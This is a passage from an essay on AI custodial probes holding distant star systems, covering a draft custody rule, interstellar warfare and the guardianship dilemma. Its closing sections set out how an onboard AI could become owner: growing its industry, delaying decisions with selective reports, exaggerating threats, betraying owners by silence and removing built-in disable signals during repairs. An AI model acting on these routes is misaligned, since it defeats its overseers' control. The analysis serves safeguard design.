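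Enforcement is the weak point. In its strongest American form, the doctrine lets citizens challenge a government's decisions in court. Beneficiaries who haven't been born can't do that, and a ruling against the commanding body would help only if the AI still obeyed it. Mirasola also acknowledges that states have argued for decades over what "the common heritage of humankind" means, so they might not agree on the terms of a trust either.

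### A draft rule

The rule below starts from the escrow agent's duty and adds protections suggested by the maritime cases and the treaties. It is addressed to the AI on board.

1. Survey the system before you change anything, and send the survey home for anyone to read.
2. You may make the changes you need to stay in repair, observe, receive instructions and report. Keep the total within the limits in your orders on machinery, power and material.
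3. Make no other change unless the eventual owners could undo it cheaply and without your help.
4. Apart from the works allowed in point 2, make no change that would make any ownership decision harder to carry out. This includes a decision to leave the system alone or to remove you.
5. Nothing you do or build gives you, the body that commands you or the state that launched you any claim to the place or to payment. Your works pass to the eventual owners.
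6. Report every change. If you can't show that a change is allowed, treat it as forbidden.
7. If you find that you have exceeded a limit, stop expanding and report it. Keep up any work that would do more damage if you abandoned it.

The last point follows the 2015 order. A swarm that lost its guidance could grind itself to dust, so an AI that has wrongly built one should keep steering it while it waits for instructions. This gives a dishonest custodian an excuse to keep its swarm running, though only after it has broken the rule.

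### Cases the rule handles badly

Suppose the survey finds a planet with living things and an asteroid due to hit it in ten years. Changing the asteroid's speed by one centimetre per second now would shift it about 9,500 kilometres along its path by then, enough to miss an Earth-sized planet in many cases. But the push would permanently change the planet's future, so the rule forbids it. Asking for permission would take 20 years at a star 10 light-years away. The rule allows the impact because it is natural, although most owners would probably want the probe to prevent it.

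An exception for irreversible changes that prevent a larger loss could defeat the rule, because a star wastes an enormous amount of energy every second and the AI could always cite that loss as a reason to build a swarm. A safer exception would cover only emergencies listed before launch, limit the tools for each one, and explicitly exclude uncollected starlight. It would not cover unforeseen dangers, however, and it might require equipment that could aim an asteroid at a planet as easily as steer one away.

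The ban on collecting starlight wastes a lot of light at a very massive star if the wait is long. If the drafters thought that light worth saving, they would have to set separate limits for such stars before launch.

"Cheaply" is another weak word. Owners with a full swarm would have the resources to undo almost anything, so a custodian might argue that almost any change qualifies. The orders should set a fixed limit on the energy and material needed to reverse a change, based on what the owners could bring with them and not on what the custodian had built.

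Small repairs can also add up. If the probe rebuilt a 79,000-tonne telescope from fresh rock every 1,000 years, it would use about 79 million tonnes in a million years, the mass of a rocky asteroid about 400 metres across. The limit on material should therefore apply to the total used over the whole custody period, and the probe should reuse old parts where it can. Even with these rules, owners who wanted a completely untouched system would not get one.

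A rival could do far more damage than any of these. If one arrived and started dismantling the planets, a custodian that followed this rule could record and report the destruction but do nothing to stop it.

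## Deciding whether to arm the probes

A custodian's ability to stop a rival with weapons depends on who the rival is and how much industry each side has. A defence that works for a civilisation with a galaxy's industry may be useless to a one-tonne machine in a burrow.

### Who the rivals could be

The most likely rival is a faction from Earth, such as a state or company that breaks an agreement to wait. Its technology would probably be close to the custodian's, and a government could punish it through its people and property on Earth. Sandberg argues that a weaker group does best by launching early and in secret, because a richer one would win an open race once technology had matured.

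A disobedient probe would be harder to deter because nobody could punish it. It might be a custodian from a neighbouring star that had started to copy itself, and it would know the other custodians' design and orders.

An alien civilisation would probably be millions of years older or younger than ours, so a probe's weapons would tend to be either far too weak or unnecessary. It would also probably be far away. By Sandberg's formula, if there were one expanding civilisation in every cube of space a billion light-years on a side, the nearest would be about 550 million light-years away on average. Aliens might also have as good a claim to the star as humanity does, so whoever orders probes to repel "rivals" should specify whether that includes aliens.

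### How a race could burn the prize

Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, modelled what happens if nobody can enforce property rights in empty star systems and each one goes to whoever lands first. The core of the model is a growth factor:

*G* = *R* / (*C* × *A*)

Here *G* is the average number of new colonies that each colony founds, *R* is the stock of resources it has built up by the time it launches, *C* is the amount of resources needed to launch one probe, and *A* is the number of probes it must launch for one to survive the trip. Faster probes take more resources to launch and are lost more often. After many generations, the only colonists left at the frontier are those who move at the highest average speed that still keeps *G* at 1. A colony able to launch a thousand probes would send them on a trip so risky that 999 were lost, using everything it had built to found a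 single new colony. This can happen without anyone wanting it, because colonists who hold back fall behind the frontier.

Sandberg doubts that a race would waste so much. Hanson's colonists advance in short hops, so selection acts over many generations, while probes that fly straight to distant galaxies go through only a few. Extreme speed also takes less territory than one might expect, because a civilisation could give each probe 100 million times as much kinetic energy by harvesting a region only 464 times as wide. But Sandberg warns that groups can no longer coordinate once they are far apart, so bad ground rules, or none, could still cause major waste.

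The disagreement depends on whether a probe can cross millions of light-years in one flight. Hanson assumes it can't, but he claims only that his assumptions, taken together, have at least a 5 per cent chance of fitting at least 5 per cent of our descendants.

*The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, a later book chapter by Hanson, assumes that behind the frontier, even a moderately developed colony can repel invaders with far fewer resources than the invasion takes. Latecomers who find the good sites taken therefore have little reason to attack established colonies, but they may fight over newly occupied ones. A custodian's dormant seed would look newly occupied no matter how long it had been there, so latecomers might fight over it too.

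In the 2025 talk *Can Goodness Compete?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes two problems that a race can cause. In the first, everyone loses by racing and would prefer to slow down together, so an agreement could in principle fix it. The second arises if some competitors have what Carlsmith calls "locust-like" values, meaning that they want only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. Such a competitor might burn a whole galaxy to reach the next one 1 per cent sooner, and it would have no reason to accept a deal to slow down.

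People who hope that good values can survive this competition often rely on what Carlsmith calls the strategy-stealing assumption. Under this assumption, someone with good values can copy every move a ruthless competitor makes and differ only in how they finally use the resources. A dormant custodian can't do this because the first move is to grow, and its orders forbid that.

How much that matters depends on whether a latecomer can take a developed place by force. One commenter on the talk put the chance that space combat mostly favours defenders at perhaps 80 per cent, and therefore estimated that unchecked locusts would destroy only about a fifth of the future's expected value. Carlsmith is wary of such confidence. If defence required a lot of resources, everyone else would have to keep arming against rivals who enjoyed building weapons. His main remedy is to stop anyone from creating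 agents with such values or letting them grow strong, but the amount of control this would require also frightens him.

### Millidge's case for the defender

In *Space Warfare Seems Mostly Defense Dominant* (2025), the AI researcher Beren Millidge makes the fullest argument that defenders have the advantage. Millidge imagines a war between two civilisations, one filling the Milky Way and the other filling Andromeda. Both have reached the limits of technology, they have roughly equal resources, and the defender is alert.

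The attacker's first weapon is the laser. Swarms of collectors around many stars would combine their output into a beam of about 10³⁵ watts, which would deliver the energy needed to pull Earth apart in about a millisecond. (Millidge writes 10 microseconds, which doesn't match his own figures.) The beam would give no warning because it travels at the speed of light. But the attacker would see the target as it was 2.5 million years ago, and the beam would take another 2.5 million years to arrive. The attacker could still hit stars and planets, which move predictably enough over five million years, but not habitats that change course at random. Millidge's defender therefore takes its stars apart for fuel and scatters its population among billions of moving habitats.

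Fast projectiles can find such habitats because they carry sensors and steer as they approach. At 0.9*c*, a one-kilogram projectile carries as much energy as 28 million tonnes of TNT. But projectiles travel more slowly than light, so a defender may see them coming. The defender doesn't have to destroy a projectile, because a laser that blinds its sensors and pushes it slightly sideways will make it miss.

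Invasion fleets do worst because they have to stop. To stop from 0.9*c*, even a perfect rocket needs a cruising mass of 4.4 tonnes for every tonne it brings to rest, and by Sandberg's formula a fusion rocket would need about 240,000 tonnes. The exhaust would point at the defenders and reveal the fleet, possibly for thousands of years. Any surviving ships would then have to build their own industry amid the defenders' industry.

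Millidge concludes that an attacker would spend far more than it could win. Wiblin presented the argument in a 2026 video for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. He infers from it that the settlement phase, perhaps a few million years long, will almost entirely decide who holds what.

A custodian would be on guard during the early phase of settlement, when Millidge's argument is weakest. He says that a surprise attack could destroy young civilisations using few resources, and that attack and defence are much more evenly matched between neighbouring stars than between distant ones. He also expects short wars early in a galaxy's history if two groups of settlers reach it at about the same time.

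### Checking the lasers and the warning times

Millidge says that a laser a few thousand kilometres wide could hit a spot a few hundred kilometres across in another galaxy. The spreading of light rules this out. For a beam of wavelength λ that travels a distance *L*, the width *D* of the laser needed for a spot of radius *r* is

*D* = 1.22 × λ × *L* / *r*

A laser with a wavelength of one micrometre would have to be 96 million kilometres wide, about 0.6 of the distance from Earth to the Sun, to focus its beam on a spot 300 kilometres in radius at 2.5 million light-years. The beam from a laser 3,000 kilometres wide would spread to a radius of about 10 million kilometres and be a billion times fainter. Telescopes obey the same law, and Millidge is about right that seeing a detail one kilometre across in Andromeda would take an array 100 times as wide as the distance from Earth to the Sun.

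*Is space warfare really defense-dominant?*, an online critique of the essay, identifies the error but overcorrects. It gives the laser's required width as 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ metres, at least a thousand times what its own formula gives. The correct width is about 96 million kilometres, which is enormous but not impossible. A solid disc that wide would have about a sixth of the area of a full collector swarm.

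The table applies the formula to shorter distances and adds two other delays. The warning time is *L*/*v* − *L*/*c*, the same lag that determined how long a probe waits for its instructions.

| Distance | Laser width for a spot of 300 km radius | Age of the aiming data when the beam lands | Warning of a 0.9*c* projectile first seen at this distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 light-hour | 4.4 metres | 2 hours | 6.7 minutes |
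| 10 light-years | 385 km | 20 years | 1.1 years |
| 60,000 light-years | 2.3 million km | 120,000 years | 6,700 years |
| 2.5 million light-years | 96 million km | 5 million years | 280,000 years |

Between neighbouring stars, then, the attacker's laser is the width of a small country rather than a planet's orbit, and the defender has about one year of warning rather than hundreds of thousands. At 0.99*c*, the warning from 10 light-years away would be only 37 days.

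Even that assumes that the defender can see a projectile 10 light-years away. It might see the flash of the launch. After that, the projectile would glow only from the heat of thin gas striking it, about 70 kilowatts per square metre of its front at 0.9*c* by Sandberg's formula. A small probe's telescope would be very unlikely to detect such a faint glow from light-years away.

The critique also disputes how little energy it takes to push a projectile aside. It estimates that moving a million-tonne projectile 100 kilometres off course during its last light-hour would take about 10²⁰ joules. The attacker would still need a million times as much energy, about 10²⁶ joules, to launch it. But to start pushing that far out, the defender must have seen the projectile when it was about 19 light-hours away, more than four times Neptune's distance from the Sun.

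The critique also calls Millidge's argument circular because it assumes equal opponents and then finds a stalemate. This is only partly fair, since launching a projectile takes more resources than deflecting it, whoever the two sides are. But a large enough difference in the two sides' resources can outweigh the defender's advantage, however great it is. The critique itself concludes that defence probably dominates between galaxies.

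### Kleitz's case for the attacker

Some military writers, by contrast, expect attackers to have the advantage in space nearer Earth. Kleitz (2025), in *In Defense of Space Offense*, starts from the classical view that defenders on land do well because they fight near their supplies, from concealed or fortified positions, while an attack weakens as it advances. Kleitz argues that most of this doesn't hold in space, where forces are easy to see and far from their bases, and little wears an attack down. The advantage therefore goes to the side that keeps the initiative, and the best defence is a "parallel offensive", an immediate and coordinated counterattack. Kleitz accepts that this gives states more reason to strike first, and suggests deterrence and arms control to limit the danger.

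People disagree about whether attack or defence has the advantage even in Earth orbit. Inkstick's *With Starlink, Ukraine Is Making Space a Defensive Domain* argues that networks of thousands of satellites are shifting the balance decisively towards defence. A defender with that many could presumably withstand losing some.

At another star, supplies matter most. Satellites get everything from the ground, but a custodian with mines and factories would fight next to its supplies, against a rival that had to bring or build its own. That restores the main advantage that Kleitz says defenders lose in space, though not for a dormant seed, which has no such supplies.

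Either side could also hide more easily, because a system like ours has roughly a million asteroids more than a kilometre across to hide in. That would help a custodian survive, but it would also help a rival build a factory unnoticed.

A parallel offensive would hardly work between stars. A counterattack on a base 10 light-years away would take at least 10 years to arrive, and the custodian may be gone by then. It could punish the attacker but not save the star. Kleitz's argument applies best to a system where two small probes have recently landed and neither has built much.

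### A probe that has just arrived

Every advantage that Millidge and Hanson attribute to the defender comes from having industry in the system. A swarm powers the lasers, factories replace losses, and sensors spread across the system warn of an attack. A dormant seed doesn't have this industry, only a workshop, some panels and a receiver.

To make the push that the critique describes, a custodian would have to deliver 10²⁰ joules in the 4,000 seconds that a 0.9*c* projectile takes to cross a light-hour. That requires 25,000 trillion watts, more than 1,000 times the power humanity now uses. Collecting that much power at Mercury's distance from a star like the Sun would take collectors covering about the area of Brazil. A seed with one megawatt of power would need three million years to supply the same energy.

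Smaller projectiles are easier to push aside. On the same estimate, deflecting a one-kilogram projectile would take 25 megawatts, which less than a hectare of panels could supply. But a rival that had built a thousandth of a swarm around its own star would have about five thousand trillion times as much power. It could launch hundreds of tonnes of projectiles every second, and the custodian couldn't hold out even if deflecting a projectile took only a millionth of the energy needed to launch it.

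Hanson and Sandberg both argue that invasion isn't worthwhile because the attacker gets nothing of value, either because long-range weapons destroy the site or because the defender ruins it first. Neither argument applies to a dormant seed, because a rival could smash the seed's asteroid and still have the star, the planets and all the other asteroids.

The rival might not attack. An essay from The Course Correct, a blog that covers catastrophic risks, defines the offence–defence balance as the cost of an attack divided by the cost of stopping it, and notes that the ratio depends on what the attacker wants. A rival that wanted the custodian's asteroid would have to fight for it, but one that wanted the star could land on the far side of the system and start building. To prevent that, the custodian would have to guard about a million asteroids. If the rival's industry doubled every year and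 the seed stayed dormant, the rival would have a thousand times its starting machinery after 10 years.

Permission to use force would therefore mean little without permission to build. A seed ordered to stay dormant but repel intruders would either lack the means to repel anyone or interpret the order to repel them as permission to build those means.

Alternatively, the seed could build only once it detects a rival coming. The warning could be long, because braking is slow and visible. A rival that slowed steadily from 0.9*c* to rest over 20 years would start braking about 9 light-years away. The first light from the braking would take about 9 years to arrive, so a seed that detected it immediately would have 11 years to prepare. If its industry doubled every year, one tonne of machinery would become about 2,000 tonnes before the rival landed, which might be enough to overwhelm a single small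 probe.

A seed ordered to build defences only when it detects a rival would leave the system nearly untouched if none appeared, but a false alarm could also start construction. Anyone able to fake the radio noise of a braking sail could trigger building at every star within range of the signal. The AI on board could also falsely report a rival, and people at home, 10 light-years away, might be unable to check in time. The order should at least require the seed to send its raw observations home before it builds anything, and to stop if no rival arrives by a fixed date.

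### When collectors look like weapons

Arming a probe can provoke the threat the weapons are meant to meet. The political scientist Robert Jervis analysed this problem in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978). A state that arms for its own safety makes its neighbours less safe, so they arm too, and everyone ends up worse off. Jervis held that the severity of the dilemma depends on whether attack or defence has the advantage, and on whether people can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. It is worst when attack is easier and the weapons look the same.

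Lasers powered by a collector swarm come close to that worst case. Millidge notes that an interstellar laser needs much the same equipment as peaceful power transmission, so having one isn't an obvious sign of hostility. For Jervis, that would be a problem, because neighbours can't be reassured by a peaceful installation that could become a weapon without looking any different.

The laser would be small. At 10 light-years, a disc 385 kilometres wide, with less than a hundred-billionth of the area of a full swarm, could focus its beam on a spot 300 kilometres in radius. If the laser ran only on the sunlight that fell on the disc, the spot would be no brighter than daylight on Earth. If it drew on a thousandth of a swarm's output, the spot would be more than 100 million times brighter than daylight, even if the laser wasted half the power. Anyone worried about such a weapon would therefore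 have to worry about every large collector swarm, whatever its orders were.

Checking from a distance would settle little. Observers 10 light-years away would need a telescope array about 150 kilometres across to make out a disc of that size. They would still have to work out whether the disc only collected light or could also emit it, and their picture would be 10 years old.

Designers could make the difference clearer by limiting how wide a laser may be. A laser one kilometre wide makes a spot 1.3 kilometres in radius at one light-hour, which is useful against an incoming projectile. At 10 light-years, the spot would be 115,000 kilometres in radius and nearly eight billion times fainter. The limit would have to cover groups of lasers too, because a few hundred small ones working in step could act as a large one.

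Short-range escort craft would cause even less alarm. The second edition of Klein's *Space Warfare* proposes "Guardian Angels", autonomous spacecraft that would stay close to a satellite and protect it, according to a review from NDU Press (2025). A custodian's escorts could guard its receiver and workshop without threatening anyone at another star, but they wouldn't stop a rival from settling elsewhere in the system.

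The essay from The Course Correct adds that a defence against one opponent can alarm others. A country that fortifies itself against a neighbour may frighten a third country into arming. Similarly, if a government armed its custodians against aliens or runaway probes, other governments on Earth would reasonably ask what else the weapons could hit. They might arm their own custodians, or abandon the agreement and race for the stars. This could happen as soon as the plans became known, long before any probe arrived.

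### Four orders on the use of force

No published proposal seems to set out graded rules for a custodial probe's use of force, so the comparison below rests on argument. Each order includes those listed above it.

| Order | What the custodian would need | What it could achieve | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report | A telescope and a transmitter | Evidence of who came, when, and what they did | The rival keeps the star |
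| Obstruct | Several craft and some spare industry | Delay, and control of the best sites | Obstruction can turn into a fight |
| Destroy intruders | Sensors across the system, weapons, and factories to replace them | The whole system, if the rival arrives small | It may fire on the owners' own messengers |
| Strike first | A long-range laser or a launcher | Possibly the loss of a rival's base at another star | It starts a war on old information |

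Every custodian should have orders to report rivals home. Reporting gives the custodian almost no extra power, and people at home can't punish a faction without knowing what it did. The custodian should send the report as soon as it sees a rival, because the rival may destroy the transmitter.

Obstruction would mean occupying useful sites, jamming the rival's signals or blocking its machines without destroying them. The order would have to be very specific, because blocking a fast-moving craft can amount to destroying it. A craft pushed off course at half the speed of light may never be able to come back. Obstruction is a milder order than destruction only if the rival has already stopped. Even then, the rival might attack if it found its factory blocked, and the custodian would have to be ready to lose or go beyond its orders.

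An order to destroy intruders works only if it allows the custodian to act early. A newly landed probe is small, but if its machinery doubled every month, it would be about 4,000 times bigger after a year. This leaves little time to find out who has arrived. People at home couldn't reply in time, so the AI would have to decide by itself.

An armed custodian could easily mistake a legitimate visitor for a rival. An arriving craft might be carrying the ownership decision, but with codes that no longer work after thousands of years. It might belong to a state that has the right to visit, or have beneficiaries on board, perhaps in digital form. The custodian could ask every arrival to prove its identity, but a well-equipped rival might have stolen the codes, and damaged equipment could keep an honest visitor from answering. If the custodian can't tell, letting the visitor in is usually the safer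 error, because a later ownership decision might still remove a rival but couldn't bring back people the custodian had killed.

Law on Earth also gives little support for using force before a dispute is settled. In *Guyana/Suriname*, the tribunal faulted Suriname for threatening force, even though Guyana was also in the wrong.

The case for striking first is the weakest. Suppose a custodian sees a small rival base at a star 10 light-years away. It sees the base as it was 10 years ago, and a laser beam would take another 10 years to get there. If the base's industry doubled every year, it would be about a million times larger when the beam arrived than it had looked to the custodian. The strike would probably fail to destroy the base and would give it a reason to retaliate. Kleitz's argument about first strikes suggests that ordering custodians to strike first would also give everyone else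 a reason to destroy them before they could fire.

### Holding a place without weapons

The simplest unarmed measure is to arrive early. An unarmed seed can still show that it came first, and people at home could agree that anyone who seizes an occupied star gets no right to it. A rival might ignore that agreement, but a company that hoped to sell its claim or borrow against it could not.

Waiting is also risky if others don't wait. The LessWrong post *Space colonization and scientific discovery could be mandatory for successful defensive AI* points out that friendly AI may end up controlled by companies, police forces or armies with no mandate to settle space. A less restrained AI could then take the space they left unsettled. Sending unarmed custodians would be a fairly modest way to give someone that mandate.

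Early arrival may matter most where a rival could use a star as a stepping stone. Sandberg describes a race to a destination 200 light-years away. One group spends most of a solar system's resources to travel at 0.83*c* and arrives in 240 years. A poorer group, able to reach only 0.55*c*, would need 361 years, but if it first gathers resources from nearby stars and then makes a dash, it can arrive in 214 years. Custodians occupying those nearby stars would hinder the poorer group only if they could stop it from using them, and an unarmed seed would have to rely on the threat of punishment at home.

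That threat is credible against a faction from Earth, and it works best before the launch. In *Preliminary Notes on Colonizing the Universe*, Millidge (2026) estimates that a probe with a one-tonne payload would need 10 to 50 tonnes of shielding and other equipment to survive the trip to another galaxy. Launching 50 tonnes at 0.9*c* would take at least nine years of humanity's current energy use. One launcher he describes is a chain of magnets hundreds of times as long as the distance from Earth to the Sun. Nobody could hide energy use or a launcher on that scale. Small probes to nearby stars would be easier to launch secretly, especially once some groups had partial swarms of their own, so inspectors would have to watch large power supplies as well as launchers.

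If a faction did launch a probe, people at home might still be able to overtake it with a faster one. A probe travelling at 0.99*c* would reach a star 10 light-years away before one travelling at 0.9*c* if it left within about a year of the first. For a star 60,000 light-years away, it could leave up to about 6,000 years later. The second probe could take the site first without fighting, though at a nearby star it would arrive at most about a year ahead. Overtaking would hardly ever work against a rival already travelling at 0.99*c*.

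Hanson argues that while the home civilisation is still growing or inventing quickly, later and richer expeditions can overrun anyone who breaks the rules. Once growth slows and everyone has the same technology, such reprisals become much harder. This favours keeping force at home while home is far ahead, instead of handing it to thousands of machines that nobody can recall. Relying on that lead also gives a faction a reason to hurry, because a rival star system could catch up before the punishment arrived.

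None of this would deter a disobedient probe, an alien civilisation or a faction that had left nothing behind on Earth. These threats are the strongest reason to arm a custodian, since only something already at the star could stop them. But the guards against a disobedient probe would probably be copies of the same design. If they had the same fault, there would be armed disobedient probes as well as the unarmed one.

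## Keeping the custodian from becoming the owner

Arming a custodian makes it harder for a rival to take a star, but also harder for the beneficiaries to get the star back. A custodian could become the owner without fighting anyone if its capability grows while the ownership decision is delayed and nobody at home can inspect the site in time to react. Eventually, removing the custodian would be worse for the beneficiaries than accepting it as the owner.

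### How custody turns into control

The custodian could complete the final stage by bargaining, without a revolt. Suppose the rightful owners could send an expedition that had a 50 per cent chance of evicting the custodian and cost a tenth of what the star was worth to them. On average, they would gain 40 per cent of the star's value by trying. If the custodian offered them half, they would be better off accepting, and it would keep the other half. If the expedition's chance of success fell to 10 per cent, trying to evict the custodian would gain the owners nothing on average, and the custodian could keep almost everything.

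The AI on board could reach that position while obeying nearly all its orders. Repairs give it practice at making things, surveys show it where the best ores are, and every emergency gives it a reason to ask for a larger workshop. People 10 light-years away see the site as it was 10 years ago, mostly through instruments that the AI controls. The AI may be able to delay the ownership decision without lying, because a truthful report that the survey is incomplete and that a rival might be coming would give people grounds to wait.

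Once ownership is decided, the AI has to judge whether the order to release the star is valid. If its orders tell it to obey only a legitimate authority, and the governments that launched it disappeared centuries ago, it might honestly conclude that nobody is entitled to command it. It would then keep the star because it believed its orders required it to.

The body that commands the probes would become their owner by a more familiar route. It holds the codes, runs the transmitter and employs the people who understand the machines. Its budget and importance depend on custody continuing, so it has a reason to judge every proposed settlement premature. Outsiders can inspect its offices, but they can't easily check what it has told a probe 10 light-years away. Replacing it might leave the probes with no recognised commander during the handover, and everyone would turn to its own staff for expert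 advice on that danger. But those staff live within reach of courts and police, so governments could still remove them.

A launching state is harder to restrain because its power would grow at home before any probe arrived. Forethought warns that seizing unowned resources within the solar system could turn one country's temporary lead into permanent superiority. The leading state might also try to block others' access to space. Forethought's *Could Space Debris Block Access to Outer Space?* finds fairly simple defences against using debris for this, such as shielding rockets and inspecting payloads, but doesn't rule out more effective ways to block access. The state could then let the ownership talks drag on while its custodians stayed in place, and by the time others lost patience, it might control the only industry able to replace them.

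Such a state would have some legal justification. No state may claim a star, but *Constraints on Interstellar Sovereignty* (2023) argues that states can extend their jurisdiction into space through their duty to oversee private missions and their ownership of what they launch.

The political scientist Daniel Deudney gives the fullest warning about military power in space in *Dark Skies* (2020). He argues that rockets have made nuclear war more likely, that equipment able to deflect asteroids could also direct them at Earth, and that a power that dominated Earth orbit could impose a world government nobody could overthrow. In *Brightening the Skies*, Crawford writes that Deudney still supports some space activity, including arms control, protection from asteroids and more space science. Crawford finds this part of Deudney's position sensible.

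Deudney's warning matters most at the launch site. A five-kilogram probe travelling at 99 per cent of the speed of light carries as much energy as about 650 million tonnes of TNT, more than ten times the yield of the largest nuclear bomb ever tested. A state able to launch thousands of them could threaten every city on Earth, whatever orders the probes had been given. Several governments should therefore control the launchers together, even if only one of them built the probes.

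### The guardianship dilemma

Governments have long had the same trouble with armies. An army strong enough to protect a government is also strong enough to seize it, a problem political scientists call the *guardianship dilemma*.

Peter Feaver's 1996 article "The Civil-Military Problematique" treats this as a problem of delegation. Civilians want a military strong enough to do anything they ask but obedient enough to do only what they authorise, and the military holds the weapons. The two leading theories, from Samuel Huntington and Morris Janowitz, relied heavily on professionalism, meaning officers' belief that they should obey. Feaver doubted that this was enough, and in *Right or Wrong?* (2025) he judges that he was "right enough in theory".

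The equivalent of professionalism in a probe is an AI whose training makes it want to hand over the star. That may be the best protection available, but people would be relying on a motive they can't observe directly.

*The Guardianship Dilemma* (McMahon and Slantchev, 2015) models the problem as a game in which a ruler chooses a general and gives him resources. The general then either stays loyal or attempts a coup. If he is still in place afterwards, he must use the same forces against an outside threat.

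Let *s* be the general's strength, which is his resources multiplied by his competence. The ruler's own defences have a strength of 1, and the outside threat has a strength of *T*. A coup succeeds with probability *s*/(*s* + 1), and the general defeats the threat with probability *s*/(*s* + *T*). If he stays loyal and survives, he enjoys a benefit *b*, which is less than 1. If he takes over and survives, he gets 1. Attempting a coup costs him *c*. He therefore stays loyal if

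*b* × *s*/(*s* + *T*) ≥ [*s*/(*s* + 1)] × [*s*/(*s* + *T*)] − *c*

Rearranging gives the smallest threat that keeps him loyal:

*T*ₘᵢₙ = (*s*/*c*) × [*s*/(*s* + 1) − (*b* + *c*)]

McMahon and Slantchev use *b* = 0.25 and *c* = 0.3 in their graphs. With those values, a general four times as strong as the ruler's defences stays loyal if the threat has a strength of at least 3.3.

In the simple version of the dilemma, a dangerous enemy forces the ruler to build a stronger army, which makes a coup more likely. McMahon and Slantchev object that a general who seized power would still have to fight that enemy himself and might soon lose what he had taken. A serious threat can therefore make him more loyal, which lets the ruler arm him more heavily.

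The model predicts no coups if the ruler knows how large the threat is. She appoints the most competent general she can find from a group that does well under her rule. If he would still be tempted to stage a coup, she gives him fewer resources than he needs to meet the threat and accepts a weaker defence.

Coups return when the general knows the size of the threat and the ruler doesn't. If she thinks the threat is probably small, she gives him few forces. He stays loyal, but a large threat may overwhelm them both. If she thinks it is probably large, she gives him more forces, and he seizes power if the threat turns out to be small. McMahon and Slantchev conclude that uncertainty about the threat, rather than the threat itself, causes disloyalty.

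### What changes at another star

The model's reassuring result depends on conditions that a distant custodian wouldn't face. The ruler has her own defences, but the owners of a distant star may have none there, in which case a takeover would be certain to succeed. In the example above, that raises the threat needed to keep the guard loyal from 3.3 to 6.

A general also loses something by staging a coup. If distance protected the custodian from punishment and this loss, *c*, fell to 0.01, the threat would have to reach 296, and a guard of strength 4 would have little more than a 1 per cent chance of surviving it. If *c* fell to zero, no threat would be large enough.

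The general's strength is fixed before he chooses, whereas a custodian could build more industry afterwards. If the site had no defences to overcome, each doubling of the custodian's strength would double the threat needed to keep it loyal. The general also knows that an enemy is coming, but a custodian might wait a million years without meeting a rival.

By contrast, the condition that causes coups in the model would be worse at another star. Home's information about rivals would be years out of date and come mainly from the custodian. If home allowed more weapons in response to reported threats, the custodian would have a reason to exaggerate those threats.

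McMahon and Slantchev advise rulers to hire able generals and ration their resources, because rulers have to pay for resources but not for competence. Rationing works less well for a probe, since a capable AI with a workshop can make its own resources from rock. A less capable AI might be safer if the job is only to wait, but it would be worse at telling a genuine release from a forged one.

The model also assumes that every general would like to rule, in the sense that *b* + *c* is less than 1, but this needn't be true of an AI. If it valued handing the star over as much as owning it, *b* would equal 1, and it would stay loyal at any strength, even with no threat and no punishment. Its loyalty therefore depends heavily on what it wants. Designers could test it for hidden loyalties before launch, but passing wouldn't prove that it had none.

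A guard can betray its employer without seizing anything. Paine points out in *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma* that soldiers can also refuse to fight off an uprising. Competent armies have less reason to save a dictator because they often survive a change of regime intact. A custodian could similarly let a rival in, in return for a share of the star. Even an unarmed custodian whose only duty was to report rivals could still betray its owners by staying silent.

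### Why strong defences protect a disobedient custodian

If star systems are easier to defend than to attack, the advantage that protects a reserve from rivals would also make it hard for the owners to take it back from a disobedient custodian.

Betrayal by the custodian could be worse than losing the star. Forethought warns that a malevolent civilisation in a well-defended system could cause enormous suffering that no one else could stop. In the earlier comparison between saved starlight and the risk of betrayal, a stolen star was worth nothing to its beneficiaries. If they would rather the star were empty than kept by the custodian, building is justified even less often than that comparison suggests.

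The owners would need some advantage over the custodian that rivals lacked. Designers could build in a weakness, such as a signal that disables the weapons. But a rival might learn the signal, and an AI that rebuilds its own parts could remove the weakness during repairs. Keeping the custodian small would be more reliable. A dormant seed gains almost nothing from defence dominance, so the owners could evict it with a modest expedition. To be able to take the star back this way, they would have to accept that a rival could take it too.

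### How temporary custody could become permanent

In the Forethought essay on path-dependence, MacAskill uses the term *lock-in escape velocity* for the way a short hold on power can become permanent. Leaders who are almost certain to stay in power for 10 years could use that time to secure another 20, and then those 20 to secure another 40. Seven such terms would total 1,270 years.

A commanding body could do the same without planning to. Suppose governments extend its 20-year mandate because they haven't agreed on ownership. During the extension, the body reports a possible rival and gets permission to build defences. At the next renewal, it argues that changing who commands the armed probes would be dangerous. Each request might be reasonable on its own, so governments should judge a renewal by the total power it would leave the custodian with, including what they granted earlier.

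AI could make such arrangements last much longer than human institutions have. MacAskill summarises an argument by Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman in "AGI and Lock-in". A government could:

1. train an AGI to understand a constitution and to have enforcing it as its goal;
2. give the AGI enough power to enforce it;
3. store copies in several places, so that no single accident destroys them all;
4. reload the original from time to time, to check that later versions still have the same goals.

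MacAskill compares the reloading to calling up the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to ask what they meant by the US Constitution.

These methods could help an honest custodian stay honest. If its constitution ordered it to hand over the star when it received a valid release, an unchanged copy of the original could catch any later version that had drifted. But the comparison would show only whether the AI had changed. If the original contained a mistake, or a secret loyalty to the launching state, the check would preserve it for as long as the machinery lasted. At a distant star, the custodian would also be running the check on itself.

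MacAskill suggests that two countries could also use AI to enforce a treaty, if each could verify that the other's military and police AIs would follow it. For custodial probes, the countries would need to do most of that checking before launch, while everyone could still examine the machines.

Lock-in could happen even if every custodian obeyed its orders. The people who write the orders must define what counts as a valid release, and they might require a vote of existing states or a signature from an existing court. Generations later, custodians might recognise only institutions that no longer existed or no longer deserved to decide. An agreed procedure for changing the definition would help, but anyone who gained control of that procedure would also gain control of the stars the custodians held.

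### Whether anyone could govern a distant star

Some writers argue that no government could rule settlements around other stars. Kevin Kohler, whom Forethought cites, observes that past empires held together with communication delays of up to about three months, roughly the time a 19th-century ship took to sail from England to Australia. A message to the nearest other star would take about 17 times as long. A commenter on the blog Overcoming Bias imagines a governor and garrison at a colony 25 light-years away. Replacements would arrive generations after anyone asked for them, so the commenter asks why the garrison would obey a distant authority.

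One answer is to send machines that gather resources and bring them home without founding a settlement. The government would then control whatever arrived. But moving resources between stars would waste much of their value, and any machines able to do it would have a lot of industry. The government would have to trust them for the same reasons it would have to trust a custodian.

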